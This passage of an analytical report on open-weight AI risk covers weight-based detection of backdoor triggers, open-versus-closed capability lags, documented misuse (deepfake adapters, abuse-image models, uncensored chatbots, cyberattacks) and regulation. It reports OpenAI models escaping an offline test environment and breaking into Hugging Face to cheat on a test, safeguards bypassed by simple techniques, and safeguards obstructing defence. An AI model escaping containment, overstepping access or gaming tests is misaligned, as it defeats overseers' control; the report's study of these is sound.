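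These figures seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies tested their models. Glarou and Jaggi treated protection as undone when a model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. The models also differed in size and the studies removed different subjects, so neither study gives a general measure of how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering.

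Data filtering still has the strongest evidence of any protection developers can build into open weights. It makes one kind of misuse slower and more expensive. None of these studies shows that it would stop a skilled attacker or work as well in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Detecting changes from the weights

A model hub often holds both a fine-tuned model and its parent, so it could compare their weights without seeing the modifier's training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a way to do this. For selected parts of each layer of a model, they subtract the parent's weights from those of the fine-tuned model:

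ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(parent)

They then use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the difference into separate components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the model's internal activity, v is the input pattern that triggers it, and σ measures how strong the change is. The strongest components tend to correspond to behaviours that the fine-tuning added. Software can compare the model's internal activity with these directions while the model runs, and flag a request that produces an unusual match.

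The researchers tested the method on models with a hidden trigger, a secret phrase that makes an apparently safe model comply with harmful requests. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss such a model, because the testers would not know the phrase. Across nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. It was less consistent at recognising questions about subjects that a developer had tried to make a model forget, detecting 36% to 95% of them in three models.

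Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of ordinary traffic. If the software watches t directions, the false-alarm rate after n requests is at most about 2t/n. The researchers watched 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 requests. A large commercial host would reach that number quickly, but a small one might take months.

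Zhong and Raghunathan also used the weights to study what developers had emphasised in versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and checked their findings against OLMo's public training data. A hub could run this kind of audit once, when someone uploads a model. Only the host can monitor requests, because doing so requires access to the model's internal activity.

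Both uses require the correct parent model, which many uploaders do not declare. Retraining as extensive as Cursor's may also change the weights in so many ways that the strongest components no longer identify any specific change. Even a clear result shows only what changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change is dangerous. The makers of the test models also had no particular reason to evade this method, whereas someone hiding a harmful change would.

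## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Controls on a closed model hold back a dangerous ability only until someone publishes the weights of another model that has it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write working attacks on software by itself, and let only selected organisations use it. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from that comparison, but if the findings are roughly right, restricting Mythos Preview delayed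 wider access to this ability by between four and five months.

### How to calculate a lag

The usual formula, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out, is

lag = D − T

where D is the date an open-weight model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or a higher one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a general index of ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day is a low point, because it grows daily until a better open-weight model is released.

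The lag at release also understates how long an ability is available only through closed models. By Raschka's count, Claude Fable 5 had reached a score of 323 on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass that score, people could get that level of ability only through closed models for 148 days, more than twice K3.1 Pro's lag at release. The 148-day figure is more relevant for judging controls on closed developers.

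### How the choice of test changes the result

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is an example of how much the measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. Yaroslavvb used a general index from Artificial Analysis, while CAISI (2026) and AISI ran their own tests.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
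| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Some tests are too easy to separate the models, and an index with many of them will show a short lag. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school competition mathematics, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

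Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which makes this much harder. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap between the developer's results and CAISI's was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen before seeing any results.

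CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 additional points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

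*How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more broadly and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may overstate it, because testers often access open-weight models through outside hosts, which may run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's results.

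The lag can even disappear on a single test. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which practised cyber tasks during training, beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Comparisons over long periods are also difficult because each benchmark suits models of a particular era, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Nearly all models from 2023 fail a benchmark that suits today's models, so their results on it reveal little about them.

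Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Measuring from the day a laboratory first had the ability would lengthen every lag. But people outside the laboratory cannot prepare for an ability that only it knows about, so for defenders the lag should probably start when they get access or a credible warning.

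### The estimates for cyberattacks

AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, which range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The seven-month figure comes mainly from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

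AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Despite its lower average in the simulated network attack, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulation had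 no defenders and no penalty for being noticed, whereas failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

GLM-5.3 then took the lead among open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result yet for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so Epoch AI's lag would match it with models from before Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic's researchers compare it with Mythos Preview itself. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's index covers cyber skills in general and Anthropic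 looked at building attacks, which is close to what Z.ai had trained the model to do.

### Whether the lag is shrinking, and where it is longest

The lag AISI measures in cyber capabilities has shrunk. It was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 does not show a further fall, but the two organisations use different tests.

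The lag in general ability shows no steady trend. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, however, uses other organisations' data and finds that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The lag has probably fluctuated between about two and eight months since 2024, and these measurements are not enough to support a forecast that it will soon reach zero.

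A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks

2^(L / 4.7)

times as long. Four months gives a factor of 1.8 and seven months gives 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend, so the real factor may be larger.

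Cyber lags tend to be somewhat longer than general ones, though CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The evidence is weakest for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, assessed GLM-5.2 as a few months behind in both cyber and biology. CAISI's biology test of the same model measured how readily and in how much detail it answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. On most biology tests, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss came close to o3, a closed model released about four months earlier. These results suggest a biology lag of months rather than years, but nobody seems to have tracked it over time as AISI and Epoch AI have tracked the cyber lag.

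### What a few months allow

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, and the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A lag of a few months is therefore enough time for a well-staffed software maker to fix many flaws.

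Getting the fixes onto people's computers takes longer. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn supports using the remaining time to find and repair flaws across the industry, and calls deployment the hard part. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to open a web page. No head start can remove this problem completely, because software makers will keep publishing fixes after strong open-weight models arrive, but they can reduce the problem by delivering each fix sooner.

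Early warning may be the most dependable benefit, since governments that test closed models can learn roughly what anyone will be able to download half a year later. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 followed in August. In biology, a similar warning might give companies that make DNA to order enough time to tighten their checks on customers and sequences, but it would not normally leave enough time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

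The lag is also a poor guide to what a model costs to run or who can run it. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model also got less far. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which slows their spread a little longer. But in 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best available models within a year. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a smaller version of GLM-5.3, with 320 billion weights, that Z.ai has already published. At four bits per weight, it would need about a tenth of Kimi K3's memory.

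People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the lag gives defenders enough time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and opposes publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities. According to The Next Web, his reason is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's company depends on open models, but Mozilla's experience supports his argument for large software makers. Papadatos has the better case for the many organisations that run old equipment or wait for a supplier to install updates.

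Closed developers and their regulators cannot decide when the preparation time ends. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, then published them. Stricter rules for American open-weight developers would not have changed that release date, and they might do little to lengthen the lag in general. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

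## Recorded harms from modified and self-hosted models

In 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes (AI-made images of real people) circulated on Telegram in South Korea, across more than 200 schools and universities and the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and most of the people police arrested were teenagers. These figures come from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In its account of the case, the foundation does not say which models produced the images or whether anyone had modified those models.

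To attribute a harm to a modified model, an investigator has to establish that AI was involved, which model was used, that someone had modified it, and that the original would not have done the same. Police can often make an arrest without knowing anything about the model. This helps explain why Williams and colleagues found so few verified cases in early 2025. They thought modified image models had plausibly produced at least some of the pornographic deepfakes in the news, but could not confirm it. The evidence has improved since then, mainly because researchers have started looking for the modified models themselves.

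### Image models made to depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a model hub that specialises in image generation. Almost every model that Civitai users tagged "Celebrity" is designed to produce realistic pictures of one particular person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. About 80% were adapters, which take little time, data or equipment to make. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone.

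The "Celebrity" tag includes people who are not very famous. More than 1,100 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models. They left out rarely downloaded variants and plain copies. About 2,080 of the labelled variants depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Nearly all of these models were on Civitai, with about 200 on Hugging Face. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. None of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

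Attribution is easy here because each of these files is a modification of a known model, but the harm is harder to measure. Hawkins and colleagues read names, tags and descriptions but, for ethical reasons, generated no images. They also point out that nobody can count the images people make on their own computers. Some of those images are presumably no more harmful than fan art.

The tags are also a poor guide to how many of the models are used to make sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% had an explicit tag. But Civitai's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have good reason to leave such tags out. Fourteen of the 100 most downloaded models depicted performers in pornography, which suggests the true share is well above 1%.

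Most makers upload only a few models, while a small number upload many, as is also the case for language models with their safeguards removed. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had uploaded only one such model, while one account had uploaded 975.

### Child sexual abuse material

The clearest evidence linking modified models to identifiable victims comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts have legal permission to view abuse material. In December 2025 they examined a dark web forum and found 202 models available, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. The charity has also documented models that offenders trained on images of a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, who was abused by someone she trusted between the ages of three and eight. Such models are clearly modified, because the offenders' own training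 is what makes them produce her likeness.

The charity calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run offline and nobody moderates the requests. CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) quotes an interview from that year in which the charity's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, said the material appeared to come from open-source software that people had downloaded, run on their own computers and modified.

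This is an informed judgement based on what offenders discuss and share, but the charity's headline counts do not separate images by model. Image files sometimes contain traces of the model that made them, but offenders can remove these. The charity also removes model names when it quotes offenders, as in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026). This sensibly avoids advertising the tools, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which developers' models are involved.

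*Harm without limits* gives the figures for AI videos, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives those for reports containing AI material. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the image counts, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the total for all confirmed reports. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers a service through which British children can report sexual images of themselves.

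| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed reports of abuse material | 291,730 | 312,030 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI images | – | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Children's reports of images they believed were fake | – | 397 | 420 |

News coverage reported a 40% rise in images, but that figure compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025. The pace in those six months was almost three times the 2025 average. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

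AI material still appeared in only about one in 640 confirmed reports in 2025, though a single report can cover many images. The true amount is certainly larger than the charity's count, because offenders exchange models and images over encrypted networks that its analysts cannot see. Some AI images are so realistic that analysts recognise them as artificial only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. As image models improve, more AI material may be mistaken for photographs and left out of the count. However, the jump from 13 videos to 3,443 may partly reflect where the analysts looked, since one large collection can add hundreds of files.

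The children's reports are weaker evidence about AI. They include images that someone may have altered with ordinary editing software, as CADE notes.

### Language models in criminal services

Researchers know much less about who is harmed by modified language models. The most detailed study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), starts from 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face and looks for services that use them. A tested sample of these models answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

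The total includes many models that nobody had stripped of safeguards. About three-quarters are compressed copies. The definition also covers original models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on the list with almost 20 million downloads. Those downloads are very weak evidence of demand for modified models, let alone for criminal ones.

The researchers collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI, and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to provide it. They identified models behind 65 of these from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Fifty-two of the 65 used at least one open-weight model from the list. The most common purpose was role-play with sexual or other explicit content, which 37 applications offered. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half of the 52 used a model commercially in breach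 of its licence.

Even on these services, harmful output is hard to trace to a particular model. About 71% of them also let customers choose an ordinary or closed model, so the output may not have come from an uncensored one. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had renamed its models, concealing their origins, but the researchers identified them from users' conversations. Others had previously reported that the service carried role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse.

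Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build one. On GitHub they found 229 applications that used the models, but judged only 14 to have a malicious purpose. Eleven of the 14 were for role-play with explicit or offensive content, including one that imitates Hitler, and the other three were for storytelling of a similar kind. 10a Labs later counted 411 malicious applications, using a larger search and looser categories.

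Some of the best-known criminal chatbots did not depend on modification. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model that had no safeguards to remove, so a duty on modifiers to preserve safeguards would not have affected it. Earlier research cited by Lin and colleagues found that some underground services send trick prompts to a model that still has its safeguards.

The study describes its count of models as a lower bound because makers can hide or misdescribe what they upload, but its broad definition raises the count of modified models. A more serious limit is that the study counts models, services and advertisements. It has no figures for victims, stolen money or successful attacks, and a forum listing may lead to no sales. The study is good evidence that people build businesses on uncensored models, mostly for explicit role-play, but much weaker evidence about how much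 crime the models add.

### Cyberattacks with open-weight models in 2026

Security companies have since tied open-weight models to real attacks. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai, China, who broke into internet-connected systems in Asia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the attacker directed the operation with a DeepSeek model and a free program that lets a model act on its own. The attacker also used models from Western companies. A senior director at Unit 42 said that AI had dramatically increased the speed and scale of the campaigns.

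In August the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups had used, but it said DeepSeek's models were generally popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise.

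Summaries of the research can easily lose that caution. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that attributes the increase to DeepSeek. The explanation below it also lists Claude Code and ChatGPT, which are products of closed developers. Counting incidents by headline would link this one to open-weight models alone.

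Both cases probably involve open-weight models, but a model's name does not show who was running it. If the Zhuhai attacker used DeepSeek's own service instead of a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could have seen the requests, much as a closed developer could. Hackers' preference for customisable models also does not establish that they customised the ones in these attacks. The doubling is hard to attribute to AI alone, since the groups might have expanded for other reasons in the same period.

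### Closed models

Attackers have used closed models in similar ways, and the developers have disclosed some of the main cases. Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate a campaign against 30 targets around the world, according to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*. Google found that government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its Gemini models at every stage of their attacks in late 2025, according to FIR Risk's *E79*. Safeguards on the developer's own servers therefore do not prevent all misuse, but they give the developer a chance to notice it, close the account and warn others.

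In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a fully autonomous AI attack had hit its systems. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 20 July that the company had turned to the Chinese model because the safeguards on American ones got in the way of its defence. The next day OpenAI said that two of its own models were responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they had escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

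One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an experimental model that OpenAI had not released. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other companies that rent out computing for AI (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026).

The incident happened at the developer, before release in the case of the experimental model. No modifier, outside host or deployer was involved, so the rules that might have prevented it are those on how developers contain their models during testing. This counts against any proposal to shift most of the regulatory effort away from developers, though critics of developer-focused oversight can fairly reply that a single incident at a developer does not show that modified and self-hosted models are safe.

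The incident is also unusually well attributed, because OpenAI knew which models it had been testing and could examine its own records. But a developer's records help outsiders only if the developer checks them and publishes what it finds. In this case, the victim went public before OpenAI named its models, and OpenAI's first account was incomplete.

### What outsiders can detect

Developers of closed models can search their logs for attacks, while nobody keeps comparable logs of open-weight models on private machines. The number of published cases therefore depends heavily on where the misuse happened:

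published cases = actual cases × chance that someone traces the case to a model × chance that they publish it

Suppose that criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times and privately run models another 1,000 times. If closed developers trace 10% of the cases on their services and publish half of those, the public learns of 50. If outside investigators trace 0.5% of the cases involving privately run models and publish them all, the public learns of five. Closed models would then appear to be misused ten times as often, although the actual numbers are equal. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell from published cyberattacks which kind of model attackers use more.

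Image abuse is easier to trace to open-weight models than email fraud is, because it leaves more public evidence. Anyone can find the adapters on a hub, and the images circulate. The recipient of a fraudulent email has no similar evidence of which model wrote it.

Some offenders choose their tools to avoid detection. Internet Watch Foundation analysts saw members of dark-web forums warn one another against making abuse images with cloud-based models, and some forums ban people who try. The members worry that a company could keep their data and identify them. Monitoring seems to deter this group, and it should work in much the same way for open-weight models hosted on someone else's server, because these offenders fear using any server they don't control. It also leaves the most careful offenders on private machines, where neither developers nor hosts can see them. A teenager who uses a "nudify"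 app on a classmate's photo is probably much less careful.

Almost none of the recorded harms were accidents. Experiments have shown that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but none of these cases involves a business that did this by mistake and harmed someone as a result. Such harm may be rare, but it would also be hard to recognise, because a customer who gets a dangerous answer from a company's chatbot cannot know that the original model would have refused.

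### Frequency and rare disasters

Image abuse involving modified models is well documented. People modify open-weight image models in large numbers to depict real women, and offenders have trained such models on images of actual victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's counts are minimums for the amount of AI abuse material in circulation, and they do not give a rate of harm per model or per user. Most people who modify models are not involved in this abuse. Published cases show that people also misuse models for cybercrime, but the cases are too few and too unevenly collected to support an estimate of how often.

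The record is much less informative about rare, severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If disasters of some kind happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

If a disaster happens once every 20 years on average, the chance of a year without one is 95%. If it happens once every two years, which would be an alarming rate, the chance is still 61%. A single year without a disaster therefore does little to show which rate is right.

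The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when models improve every few months. GLM-5.3 has been public only since August 2026, and years of experience with weaker models provide little evidence about its risk. No one can estimate the frequency of biological attacks from that of deepfakes, because biological attacks require different skills and motives and attract far fewer people.

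Capability tests are better evidence about such risks because they can be run before a disaster happens, but they measure what a model can do, not how many people will try to cause harm with it. Records of failed attempts would help estimate that number, since failures should be much more common than disasters. A closed developer can look for failed attempts in its logs, but someone who asks a privately run model for help with a weapon and gets a useless answer leaves no record that anyone else can examine.

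## Arguments over where in the chain to place legal duties

Proposals for dealing with dangerous AI models fall into four broad positions. The first would place legal duties only on the largest developers, and the second would place them on the organisations that deploy AI. The third would hold developers responsible for what people predictably do to their models. The fourth, held by many defenders of open weights, would rely mainly on protections outside the AI industry, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of these positions often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different harms in mind.

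### Volume harms and single-actor harms

Volume harms, such as sexual deepfakes and email fraud, grow with the number of people who misuse models and how often they do it. A single-actor harm, such as the release of an engineered virus, needs only one person or group with the right help. A rule that stops most misuse greatly reduces volume harms but may do little to prevent single-actor harms.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produce models without safeguards. Suppose that authorities stopped 99% of them, leaving about ten. If every account contributed equally to a volume harm such as abusive images, the harm would also fall by 99%, and the last ten would matter little. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one suitable model. If each of n producers independently gives that person a chance q of finding one, the chance of finding at least one is

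P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 30%, P is almost 100% with 1,055 producers and still 97% with ten. The ten remaining producers may decide whether an attack can happen.

These numbers are invented. People who lose one model may move to another, so volume harms might fall by much less than 99%. The drop would be largest where each model serves a single purpose, such as an adapter that depicts one particular woman. Many of the models that 10a Labs counted are too weak to help with a weapon, so the last ten might include no dangerous ones. Cyberattacks belong in both categories, because routine extortion does its harm through volume, while one attack on a power grid could be a disaster.

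### Marginal risk

Many defenders of open weights argue that a release matters only if it adds to the dangers that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the added risk from open-weight models. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show an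 increase in risk, but did not conclude that they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because someone with no photo-editing skill could make them with a fine-tuned model, often on an ordinary laptop, and good defences seemed hard to find. The image finding has held up well. The software finding is about the models of early 2024, and GLM-5.3 can now build complete attacks by itself.

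How much risk a release adds also depends on what the analyst compares it with. A model may add a lot to what people can find through a web search but almost nothing to what another open-weight model already offers. A comparison with closed models has to account for their safeguards sometimes failing too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

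Small increases in risk can also add up, as OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) point out. If each of ten releases raises the risk of some attack by 10%, together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Models well behind the best closed models would get lighter treatment, while any that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. The framework also calls for defined triggers for retesting, because comparing models at release cannot show how later fine-tuning will change them.

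### Duties on the largest developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case for regulating the developers of the most capable models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use. Models also spread quickly. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but people posted them publicly within a week.

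Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments support the writing of safety standards, require developers to report on their work, and make sure they comply. The strictest tool would be a licence. Before releasing a powerful model widely, a developer would have to show that it had met the standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. A second licence could cover development itself, because someone might steal a model before its release. They compared this second licence with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States before anyone can test them.

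The proposal also covered open release. Anderljung and colleagues thought developers might have to withhold the weights of a dangerous model until they could show that releasing it was safe, much as security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until its maker can fix it. They considered licensing appropriate only for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than most newcomers.

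Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to focus on a few firms, but they would select them by characteristics of the company instead of its models. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, small models that were very good at mathematics and programming. Such models improve when they have more computing time to work on an answer, which training compute does not include. Some risks also do not come from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

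Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies above that threshold might have to report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any of their systems. Regulators would then not need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is the question behind the EU's one-third test. A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law.

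Almost every modifier and host would fall below the $1 billion trigger, and so would some developers of capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may cover too little if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They argue that the most advanced companies would still pose distinctive risks and need oversight. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everyone else. They say strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

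That reply is a good defence of regulating large developers, but it includes the concession that regulating them alone may not be enough. The possible future it describes has partly arrived in cybersecurity, where anyone can download weights that are only a few months behind the best closed models.

### Duties on uses and deployers

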